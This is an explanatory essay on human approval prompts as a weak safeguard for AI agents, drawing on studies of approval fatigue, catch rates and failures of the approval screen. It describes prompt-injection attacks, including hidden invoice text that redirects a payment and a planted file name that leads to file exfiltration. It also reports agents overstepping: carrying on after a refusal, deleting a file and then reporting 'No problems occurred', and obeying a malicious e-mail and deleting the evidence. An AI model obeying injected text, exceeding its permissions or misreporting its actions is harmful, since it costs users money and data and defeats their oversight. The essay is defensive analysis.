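# Human approval and trust in the source as weak safeguards for AI agents

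## What an approval step is and what it has to do

An approval step is a point at which a system stops and waits for a person to say yes or no before it carries out an action. A bank uses one when it requires two signatures on a large transfer. Approval steps are now among the most common safeguards on AI agents. Here, an agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, such as sending an e-mail, changing a file, running a command or paying a bill. The request that appears on the screen before the action runs is called an approval prompt, and the person who answers it is the approver.

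Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed the public documentation of 21 agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent is working, 16 let the user limit what the agent can reach, such as which folders it may open, and 14 let the user write rules for it. All 21 rely on a person in at least one of these ways. Wang and colleagues justify this reliance mostly by pointing to missing information. An instruction like "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants, and a more capable model cannot recover facts that nobody gave it. That seems right, but it only supports asking a person who has the missing facts, and the person at the screen often does not have them.

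Programmers were the first to see approval prompts, in coding tools, and the general public began to see them in the autumn of 2026. Meta announced Muse, a free personal agent, in the United States on 8 September. Ingham (2026) reported in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* that Muse had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada by 9 November. OpenAI launched its own always-on agents, called Dots, on 29 September. At first, a Dot on a personal account required a plan that starts at $100 a month. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that OpenAI opened Dots on 2 December to people worldwide who pay $20 a month. Dots will soon have their own e-mail addresses.

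US subscribers can have OpenAI's Dot check out for them in an online shop, but they must approve every purchase. Meta's Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or buys something, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) adds that each purchase needs its own approval even when the user has already connected the store and saved a card. Neither agent asks about every action. A separate program called Sentinel allows each action Muse suggests, blocks it, or refers it to the user. OpenAI lets users define what a Dot may do on its own, according to its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

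### One payment, from e-mail to bank

Office work is a natural use for such agents. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes an OpenAI anecdote about an early tester whose Dot noticed he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. A similar agent could pay the invoices its user receives.

Suppose a company uses an agent as an accounts assistant. The agent reads the accounts mailbox, matches invoices to orders and prepares payments to suppliers. It is not allowed to pay them without approval. A clerk approves payments under £10,000, and the finance director approves anything larger.

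An e-mail arrives from a packaging firm that has supplied the company for six years. An invoice for £8,400 is attached, with a note that the firm has changed banks. The agent finds the matching order, copies the new account number from the invoice and proposes a payment. In the software, this proposal is a call to the bank's payment system that specifies the payee, account number, amount, date and reference.

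The clerk sees only a one-line prompt asking whether to pay the packaging firm £8,400 for its latest invoice, with one button to approve and one to refuse. She knows the supplier, a load of boxes came last week, and the amount looks about right. She does not know that the account number is new, because it is not on the screen and the company gave the job of reading the e-mail to the agent.

The clerk clicks yes. The software sends the call, and the bank pays whatever account number is in it. The payment is correct if the supplier really did change banks, but if a thief wrote the e-mail, the money is lost even though she approved the payment.

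A thief could have done this in two ways. One is social engineering, which means getting a person or an agent to do something harmful by deceiving them rather than by breaking software. A false notice about a new bank account is an example. The other is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The invoice might carry a line of white type on a white page, telling the assistant to use a different account number and leave the change out of its summary. The clerk would then be the last defence, but she could not see the hidden text and would have only the summary written by the agent that had read it.

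According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), OpenAI says its defences make an attack through text hidden in a web page less likely to succeed, but cannot rule one out. In June 2026, the company added a Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT. *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a setting that turns off live browsing, agent mode and deep research so that attackers cannot use prompt injection to steal data.

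### Four conditions for protection

The clerk's yes protects the company only if all of the following hold:

1. She attends to the request.
2. She can tell what the action will do and whether the company wants it.
3. The screen shows the action truly.
4. The software then runs that action and no other.

Strength in one requirement does not make up for a lack of another. Even a careful clerk will approve a theft if the information on the screen is misleading.

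Attention is the condition people worry about most. Wang and colleagues point out that one request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, and they describe users becoming "OK-button machines". Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93 percent of its prompts. Kantra cites this figure in a warning about consumer agents in *Meta wants you to trust Muse, its new AI agent* (2026). Meta executives also say, in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), that asking about every small action can lead people to approve by reflex.

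An approver who reads every word of a prompt may still be unable to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to the accounts assistant. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor summary totals only. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains injected instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The problem is where the file came from, several steps earlier, which the prompt does not show.

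Hossain and colleagues conclude that a reviewer has to know what the user originally allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how the earlier steps connect the two. An ordinary prompt covers only what is about to happen, and only in part. The clerk likewise lacked the history she needed, which was that the company had never paid this account before.

Faithful display is a stricter form of the requirement that the screen show the action accurately. The screen must show the action that will be carried out, taken from the action itself and not from the agent's description of it. The source of the text matters because an attacker may have reached the agent. If the agent also writes the line that the clerk reads, one hidden sentence in an invoice can change both the payment and its description. To avoid this, Hossain and colleagues fill their approval screen from a separate recorder, which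 logs the calls the agent issues and ignores what the agent says about them. The clerk's one-line prompt is a milder failure, because it gives the correct amount but omits the only field that mattered to the thief.

An approval also needs binding, which means that it is valid only for the exact action that the approver reviewed. Suppose the clerk had approved the old, correct account number, and the agent had then read the thief's e-mail and changed the number before the payment went out. Without binding, her approval would also apply to the new account. Hossain and colleagues guard against this by checking again whenever the details of an action change after the review.

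Consumer agents also raise a looser version of the problem, in which a permission covers more than the person had in mind. A user who lets a Dot sign in to a website approves the login, but the Dot then stays signed in until the session expires, as Xcelcor notes. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), drawing on a Guardian report, describes a similar problem with a standing rule, which is a permission given in advance for a whole class of actions, so that no prompt appears. Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, had a setting switched on that allowed Muse to reply to messages on Facebook Marketplace. Robb says that in late September 2026 Muse used it to arrange for a buyer to collect a keyboard from his building. He had expected another prompt before any visit, and he was out. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. The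 harm was trivial and there was no attack, but Robb's permission to send replies had also let Muse make an appointment.

### Trusting the source instead of judging the action

Even if the clerk's screen shows the account number, she can't tell from eight digits whether the account belongs to the supplier. She could call the supplier on a number from an old invoice, and a cautious accounts department would have her do so. But on a busy afternoon she is more likely to look at who is asking, and to approve the payment if the e-mail came from the supplier's address or the finance director forwarded it with a note to pay today.

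This is source trust: accepting a request, a message or a program because of who it appears to come from. Written out as an argument, it runs:

- This comes from X.
- X is trustworthy.
- So this is safe.

Much of the time this is a sensible way to think. Most mail from a supplier of six years is honest, and a clerk who telephoned about every invoice would pay very few of them. But the argument can go wrong at each line. The clerk has seen only X's name in a sender field, and a thief can forge a name or take over a mailbox. X may also be honest but mistaken, since the thief may have already fooled the finance director. Even when both premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because people judge trustworthiness over many dealings, and that judgment doesn't establish that this one payment is safe. The clerk is betting that a request from this source is like the earlier ones.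 The bet works well against ordinary mistakes but badly against a deliberate attacker, who will choose a name that the clerk already trusts.

The source of a request is harder to identify when an agent passes it on. The clerk's prompt comes from the company's own assistant, which may have been right for months, but the assistant took the account number from an e-mail. If she approves the payment because the assistant is reliable, she is also trusting whoever wrote that e-mail. The agent can make the same mistake one step earlier, by acting on a message because it seems to come from the director. People who install a program because they know the developer's name reason the same way.

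### Preventing harm, recording consent, assigning blame

Companies have reasons to want an approval besides stopping a bad payment. An approval can record consent, so that anyone can later check that a person with the authority to agree did so. It can also assign blame, because it attaches a name to the decision.

After the theft, the company in the example has a log entry showing that the clerk approved a payment of £8,400 to the packaging firm on Tuesday afternoon. The record is complete, and it helps people assign blame. The software vendor can point out that its agent never pays without permission, and the finance director can point to the clerk. The approval step failed only at preventing harm, and nobody could tell from the log that it was useless for that purpose.

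Records are still useful. According to Meta, Muse shows its users a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do, and such a trail helps people find mistakes and undo some of them. Consent also matters in itself. Someone whose agent buys a coat without asking has a fair complaint even if they like the coat. But the clerk's log entry is weak evidence that she consented to the payment that was made. She agreed to pay a supplier she knew, not the account that received the money, which no one showed her. Where the law requires human oversight of an AI system, as the EU's AI Act will for high-risk uses, a log of clicks could similarly be mistaken for oversight.

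Blame can prevent some harm indirectly, since a clerk who expects to answer for her decisions will probably pay more attention and may even ring the supplier. But it does not put the account number on the screen or stop the software from changing the payment after she has approved it.

To test whether an approval step prevents harm, someone has to give approvers harmful requests and measure the share they refuse, called the catch rate. The catch rate means little alone, because an approver who refused everything would have a perfect one but would also block every legitimate payment. Hossain and colleagues make the same point about approval screens, and their experiment also counts how many harmless requests people approve. A false refusal is the refusal of a harmless request that somebody wanted. In an accounts department, it leaves a supplier unpaid for finished work.

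## Why people approve out of habit

People pay less attention as they answer many similar approval prompts, which is usually called approval fatigue. An approver who has stopped reading gives the same answer to a safe request and a dangerous one. If a clerk in the accounts department has approved forty ordinary supplier payments since lunch, the next one looks ordinary too.

Psychologists knew the factors that lead to habitual approval long before AI agents existed. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a paper on people who review AI-written code, cites two of these factors. Mackworth showed that people get worse at keeping watch over a long stretch. People also respond less to an alarm after hearing many false ones.

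### Phones and browsers

In 2011, Google's Android Market showed users a list of what an app would be able to do, such as read their contacts or send text messages, before they installed it. Users could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online, and 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app.

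People misremember, and some like to appear careful, so the researchers also met 25 users in a coffee shop. Without mentioning security, they asked each user to install a coupon app on their own phone and talk through what they were doing. They excluded one person who had never installed an app without help. Of the other 24, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but did not look, and ten did not know it existed.

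Three of the ten participants who knew about the list said without being asked that they used to read it but had stopped. Felt and colleagues suspect fatigue was the cause, since about 90 percent of apps showed a list of permissions. One participant had once worried about apps that requested her location, but gradually stopped worrying because so many did. Three participants are weak evidence that people read the list less over time, though, and fatigue can't explain why ten others had never noticed it. Two of those ten had mistaken it for legal terms of use. A fifth of the 25 participants did use the list as Google intended, and could describe a particular installation they had cancelled because of its permissions.

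*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found a much less gloomy result for browser warnings. The study used data that Firefox and Chrome collect from consenting users to examine how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings, mostly in May and June 2013. Each warning filled the page, and the user could turn back or click through to the site. Malware warnings are for sites that may infect the computer, phishing warnings are for sites that imitate others to steal passwords, and certificate warnings appear when the browser cannot confirm a site's identity.

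| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, people turned back most of the time. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, probably partly because it was often wrong. Nearly every malware and phishing warning was genuine, but certificate warnings also appear when a site's owner has misconfigured it. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work that found such false warnings on a fifth of the thousand most popular sites using certificates. Chrome also didn't remember a user's decision to trust a site, as Firefox did by default, so a Chrome user with a badly configured favourite site saw the same false warning on every visit.

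Some of the gap between the two browsers has nothing to do with attention. Chrome didn't let users open some important sites, such as PayPal, when their certificates failed, which removed cases where people would probably have turned back anyway. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. Extra clicks seem to matter little. Getting past a malware warning took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, but Chrome users still did it more often.

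The timing data look more like fatigue. Chrome users clicked through 81.8 percent of warnings about the most common certificate error and 57.4 percent of the rarer warnings about expired certificates. They also clicked through the common warning faster, with about half the clicks coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate. Technical skill did not prevent click-throughs. People running Chrome's experimental nightly version, who tend to be advanced users, clicked through 54.8 percent of malware warnings, although not every warning showed this pattern.

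In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they met real warnings. They wrote that browser makers' recent improvements to the design of warnings had raised the share of people who heeded them.

So people do not ignore every security message. The Firefox malware warning was rare and almost always correct, and users who heeded it usually gave up only one website. The Android permission list appeared for nearly every app, though most were harmless, and users who heeded it had to go without the app. An agent's approval prompts are much more like the Android list.

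### What users of a coding agent do

Claude Code's manual setting makes the agent ask before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests, a figure now cited in discussions of consumer agents. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent and estimated that the prompts require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions every day. Users rejected Claude's plans for upcoming work much more often, turning down 39 percent of them.

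Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people scrutinise plans but approve commands with little thought, which is probably part of the explanation. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to get a different one, and a plan contains far more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder. Even a developer who read everything would reject more plans than commands. The rise from 93 to 97 percent is just as hard to interpret, because an agent that made fewer silly requests would also cause it.

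Many users have got rid of the prompts. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one standing rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Some of these rules are narrow, but 5 percent allow any shell command, and another 43 percent allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind is almost as permissive in practice, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere as easily as a shell command can.

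Anthropic's wording is unclear about whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule, so users with nearly unlimited rules make up either about 48 percent of active users or about 24 percent. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62 percent of users had switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

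People who switch off the prompts can still supervise the agent. dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have shifted their attention from individual requests to the work as a whole. That is a reasonable way to catch an agent heading in the wrong direction, but it is much less useful against a single command that deletes a database, because the data is gone before anyone can interrupt.

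### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Anthropic argues that an approval rate as high as 97 percent suggests people are clicking by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate alone can't establish it, because nearly everything an agent asks to do is harmless.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 10,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves the other 9,990, for an approval rate of 99.9 percent, which is higher than that of Claude Code's users. Someone who approves everything unread has a rate of 100 percent. The two rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points, even though the first reviewer stops every dangerous request and the second stops none.

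| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused, of 10 | Harmless requests refused, of 9,990 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Careful but overcautious | 10 | 290 | 97% |
| Refuses 300 requests at random | 0.3 on average | 299.7 on average | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The overcautious reviewer and the random one both approve 97 percent of requests, as Claude Code's users do, but the overcautious reviewer catches every dangerous request and the random one catches almost none. Users refuse the other 3 percent, which is 300 requests in the table. If danger is as rare as in the table, that is thirty times the number of dangerous requests, so most of the refusals must have other causes. Perhaps the user preferred another approach or had changed their mind about the task.

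The important measure is the share of dangerous requests that people catch. To measure it, a researcher has to know which requests are dangerous, and the simplest way to know is to plant them.

### One dangerous command among the ordinary ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command. It did so when announcing that an automated reviewer would replace permission prompts as the default in Claude Code on most plans. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which took place in a separate environment rather than in their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed,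 so nothing dangerous could run.

The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. The automated reviewer, a model that decides in place of the person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that it allowed. Both stopped 137 commands, and 110 got past both. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the automated reviewer stopped by itself.

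With a catch rate of 13.6 percent, a person would approve, on average, between 8 and 9 of the 10 dangerous requests in the earlier example. If that person refused no harmless requests, the approval rate would be 99.99 percent, and no one could tell from it that anything was wrong.

The catch rate also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence that approval fatigue affects people who supervise agents, but the late figure is based on few people. The overall rate was 13.6 percent, close to the early one. If no group did better than 17 percent, at most about 300 testers can have seen the planted command that late, which means at most about 15 refusals.

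Anthropic does not report the group sizes or whether it randomized the command's position. If testers who clicked fast were more likely to reach fifty prompts, part of the drop would come from the higher share of fast clickers at that point rather than from tiredness.

The early figure is arguably more worrying. About five in six testers approved a dangerous command near the start, before a long run of prompts could have worn them down. They may have brought the habit from other software. Some may not have understood the command, which is a separate problem from inattention. Or they may not have cared what happened to a test environment, where they had no files of their own to lose.

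Research on browser warnings had the same problem. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study in which 80 percent of Firefox users clicked through a certificate warning on their bank's website. More than 40 percent of the participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. When Akhawe and Felt measured what people did on their own computers, with a slightly newer version of the warning, the rate was 33 percent. Developers protecting their own work probably also catch more than 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, but this experiment can't show how many more. However, people tend to be more careful than usual when they know someone is evaluating them, which may have raised the rate in the experiment.

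Each tester saw only one planted command, so the group's 13.6 percent rate is a poor guide to how careful any individual is. Perhaps about one tester in seven is reliably careful, or perhaps every tester is careful about one time in seven. A company could handle the first case by choosing its approvers well, but that wouldn't help in the second, because every candidate would be equally careful.

Anthropic commissioned the experiment and reported it in the announcement of the product that won. The announcement does not list the commands it calls clearly dangerous, or give a false-refusal rate for the testers or the automated reviewer in these sessions. Without those rates, readers cannot tell how much harmless work was blocked to reach the 89 percent. In its March post, Anthropic reported that the reviewer at the time blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions, but that figure came from 10,000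 actions in its own employees' work.

The text calls the participants professional testers, but a chart caption, which Willison (2026) reproduces in a blog post, calls them developers. Willison accepts that asking people to click OK every few steps will not keep them safe, and adds that the automated reviewer still let 11 percent of the commands through.

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background approved or refused each of 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the task. Participants blocked 59.6 percent of that overreach and allowed 94.1 percent of the actions the task required. They had little chance to form a habit of approving, because they saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of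 these called for a refusal. Neither percentage would carry over to a developer who answers 200 prompts a day.

### Habit and pressure in ordinary work

Habits can take months to form, but experiments last only an hour or so. The closest thing to a long record comes from open-source programming, where people review changes to a program, called pull requests, that agents propose. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

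The reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since the approval rate for changes written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June. The agents' changes had not become smaller either. Yu and colleagues lean towards habit as the explanation, reasoning that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely.

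That argument calls for caution because the agents received updates during 2025, and better code would also attract fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably more because of a growing queue than slower reading. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* found that approvals rise steadily and without sudden jumps, which supports the behavioural part of the argument, but it found no matching decline in the language of the comments. Even in the last tenth, the reviewers approved fewer than half of what they saw. People approve finished code and plans far less readily than permission prompts.

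Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked about seven types of action, from accessing the internet to running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64 percent often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Of all the developers surveyed, 21 percent often let an agent read even passwords or other sensitive files without close review.

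Developers who knew about the dangers did not report being more careful. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Bad news is unlikely to have made people careless. The survey relies on self-reports, and developers who follow the news may also be more candid about their shortcuts. Either way, the result gives little support to the idea that a warning e-mail to staff would fix the problem.

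For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstated how careful they were. In the same survey, 70.1 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, which seems inconsistent with fewer than half reading the requests carefully.

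Most respondents sensibly looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6 percent) and at requests they had not expected (63.6 percent). This works when a dangerous request looks unusual. But the clerk's payment to a supplier of six years looks routine, and a thief who knows how accounts departments work will take care to keep it looking routine.

Some approvals that look like fatigue are decisions to save time. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours to deliver something they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Another complained that the agent loses its speed advantage when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Reading a prompt takes a few seconds every time, and skipping it nearly always does no harm. A rested approver under the same deadline would face the same choice, so shorter shifts or rotating the job may help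 less than they would if the cause were fatigue. Salerno and colleagues also warn toolmakers against treating a long run of approvals as a stable preference. Software that learns from approvals given in a hurry will turn them into a standing rule.

People also have little reason to read approval requests if refusing them has no effect. When a user refuses a request, coding agents generally look for another way to finish the task, which is often what the user wants. But one interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the agent eventually stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach avoided the actions they had refused.

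Salerno and colleagues suggest that users need a way to separate two kinds of refusal. Telling an agent not to open a particular password file leaves it free to look for the password elsewhere, while telling it not to do anything that requires the password rules out the whole approach. Most approval prompts offer one button for both. If the clerk refuses a payment to the new account because it looks wrong, and the agent comes back ten minutes later with the same payment split in two, her refusal has only delayed the payment.

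## Why people approve actions they do not understand

Suppose the clerk is rested, has no deadline and reads every word on the screen. To judge a request, she still has to know what the action means, what it will cause, and whether it fits the job the company gave the agent.

She could fail at any of these. She may not understand a prompt that shows the raw call to the bank's system, full of codes and abbreviations. A request to update a supplier's record may be in plain English, but she may not know that the system will use the account number in that record for every later payment. And a payment she understands completely can still be wrong, for example because a colleague has already paid for the same boxes by card.

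These gaps in understanding also have different remedies. A course or a glossary can explain what a command means. To learn what effects the command will have, someone has to look at the files and settings it will change or use. Only a person who knows what the company wanted can say whether the command matches that.

In a survey of 115 software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0 percent said they fully understood what their agents do, yet 62.6 percent doubted that agents were really taking the actions they claimed to take. These answers are consistent if respondents meant that they understood what they could see. One interviewee said "I only understand the output of what it's giving me", and almost half of the 18 interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Most respondents (73.9 percent) review an agent's changes by hand, which helps them find out what it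 did, but an approver has to decide before there are any changes to review.

### Commands that damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents destroying, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most come from GitHub, where programmers share code and report problems with it. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set, and then reviewed its labels.

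User review was a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. These add up to 111, so six reports belong to both groups.

Poor information appears in the reports less than half as often as switched-off prompts, but this may understate how much it matters. Someone who has switched off the prompts can't misunderstand one, and Zhong and colleagues argue that people switch them off partly because the prompts are unhelpful. People who complain on GitHub are also more likely to blame the tool than to write that they approved something they couldn't read. The reports show how approvals fail, but not how often, because nobody knows how many approvals went well.

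Some prompts are hard to read. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a single file. Codex asked permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error and stopped if it didn't, made the replacement, and then searched the file for both words. The steps were sensible, but the user had to decode a line of code full of punctuation to approve a one-word edit. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about the editing command inside the script. Choosing it would have allowed any later edit of that type, to any file, without approval.

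A short command such as "python3 setup.py" can be worse. It runs the Python program in a file called setup.py. Programmers have used that file name for years for the script that installs a project, so the request looks routine. Even an approver who knows Python can't tell from the prompt what the program will do, because the prompt doesn't include the file's contents.

In one reported attack, an attacker planted instructions for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, in a file name. Copilot followed them and asked to run setup.py, which, when run, sent files from the user's computer to the attacker's server. The approval prompt was accurate, and a careful reader would have found nothing wrong with it.

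Reading setup.py first would have helped the approver only if the harmful line was in that file. A script can call a second script, which can load a package that someone else wrote. Zhong and colleagues describe a build command, "cargo build", that runs code from every package a project depends on. One malicious package is enough to read the user's login keys. To know what such a command will run, the approver would have to read all the code it can reach, which would take longer than doing the job without an agent.

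Agents can read much faster than people, but they did not do well either. Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 projects of 10 to 41 lines of code, each with a routine command that secretly did damage. For example, a clean-up script also deleted the documentation, and a code checker deleted source files. Copilot and an early 2026 version of Claude Code each let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user about the other, which was a different project for each agent. Codex ran into its own file access restrictions each time and asked the user to lift them. The researchers did not count this as a success because Codex's requests included the command but not its hidden effects.

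Asking the agent afterwards does not help much. Among the reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the harm, 68 percent describe it carrying on as if nothing had happened. One agent erased a file and then reported "No problems occurred".

### Whether the action fits the task

Zhong and colleagues then repeated the test with a file system that listed every changed file after each command and could undo the changes. Given this list, Claude Code reversed the damage in eight of the 11 projects. In one of the other three, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but considered it a normal part of deployment. In another, a setup script overwrote the user's configuration with default values, which Claude judged to be expected during installation.

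Claude knew what those commands had done but not whether the user had wanted that, which it couldn't have learned from the code. The user would probably have known at a glance.

People have an advantage in judging whether an action fits the task, and they seem to use it. Of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65 percent said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task or goes in the wrong direction, and 51 percent when it changes more than they asked. Only 34 percent named a risky or destructive command as a reason. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67.3 percent of practitioners were less willing to grant a request that did not match the task.

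This advantage depends on the user seeing enough to compare the action with the task. In one complaint collected by Zhong and colleagues, a permission window scrolled past the agent's explanation, so the user saw the request without the reason for it. A request can also allow more than it appears to. An interviewee told Salerno and colleagues about asking an agent to change one project and giving it access to the whole workspace. The agent also changed other projects, which the permission allowed but the interviewee had not wanted. Some harm shows only across several steps, so no single request looks out of place, as with the invoice rows that reached the auditor.

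### A game of spotting bad commands

A browser game gives some idea of how often people misjudge a command, which accident reports cannot show. Players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) reports that players approved about a third of the threats on average, across over 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions.

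They were much better at some than others:

| Threat | Share approved |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes, such as a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | 33.4% |
| Reading files out of bounds, such as stored passwords | 35.0% |
| Three harmful scripts with familiar names | 52.5% |

Even the 11.7 percent probably overstates how many people misread a command to wipe the disk, since 7 percent of players approved everything.

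The scripts in the last row all start with "npm run", which JavaScript programmers type many times a day. Like "python3 setup.py", it runs whatever the project's files specify under a given name. Players approved "npm run analyze" 64.7 percent of the time, more often than any of the other 36 threats. Unlike the approver of setup.py, they could see the script's contents in the agent's log, just above the prompt, including a command that sent the results to an outside server. Wauters suspects that players did not read the log closely. Some may have read it without recognising what that command did. Other attacks that stole data or ran outside code got through only 28.4 percent of the time, so a familiar name improved the attacker's chances.

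The players' refusals of harmless commands also suggest that they judged commands largely by how alarming they looked. They blocked "rm -rf dist/" 45 percent of the time. "rm -rf" deletes a folder and everything in it without asking, and it appears in many stories of lost work, but "dist" normally holds files that the computer can rebuild in a minute. They also blocked, 43 percent of the time, a command that stopped a process occupying a network port. Judging commands by their appearance catches crude attacks and careless accidents, but an attacker who can choose the wording of a command will pick one that looks dull.

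Players split almost evenly over whether to let the agent read .zshrc, a file of personal settings, with 45.9 percent approving. The screen did not show enough to decide, because some programmers keep passwords in that file and others keep nothing sensitive there. Even an approver who understood the command completely would need to know whose computer it was.

The overall result makes human reviewers look better than they would at work, because about 34 percent of the commands in the game were threats and the players knew to look for them. A player who refused two-thirds of the threats and a fifth of the harmless commands would refuse about 23 threats and 13 harmless commands out of every 100, so most refusals would be correct. If the same person reviewed 10,000 requests at work, 10 of them dangerous, they would refuse about 7 dangerous requests and 2,000 harmless ones at the same rates.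 Only about one refusal in 300 would prevent any harm, and the rest would delay harmless work. Hardly anyone would keep refusing that often, and once they relaxed, they would catch fewer threats too.

Anthropic's experiment planted one command per session, and testers caught 13.6 percent of them, compared with two-thirds in the game. The rarity of planted commands is likely one cause of the gap, along with the differences in commands and people.

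Players could also catch every threat by refusing everything. About 35 percent of players caught every threat, but only 20.8 percent of players did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the harmless commands. Players probably did worse than they would at work, because they were racing a clock, errors froze the game for a few seconds, and their own files were not at risk. The comparison between commands is more trustworthy than the overall score, because the same conditions applied to every command.

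### Noticing that the agent is deceiving its user

The clerk mostly reads what the agent has written, so it also matters whether people can tell when an agent's work has gone wrong. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people online for *Are You Sure?* and gave each three of nine tasks to do with an agent's help. They planted an attack in every task. In one, a CV contained hidden text that made a hiring agent favour the candidate. In another, a travel agent program added ten dollars to a competitor's fare. In a third, a mail agent obeyed a malicious e-mail, sent the attacker personal information from other messages, and deleted the evidence.

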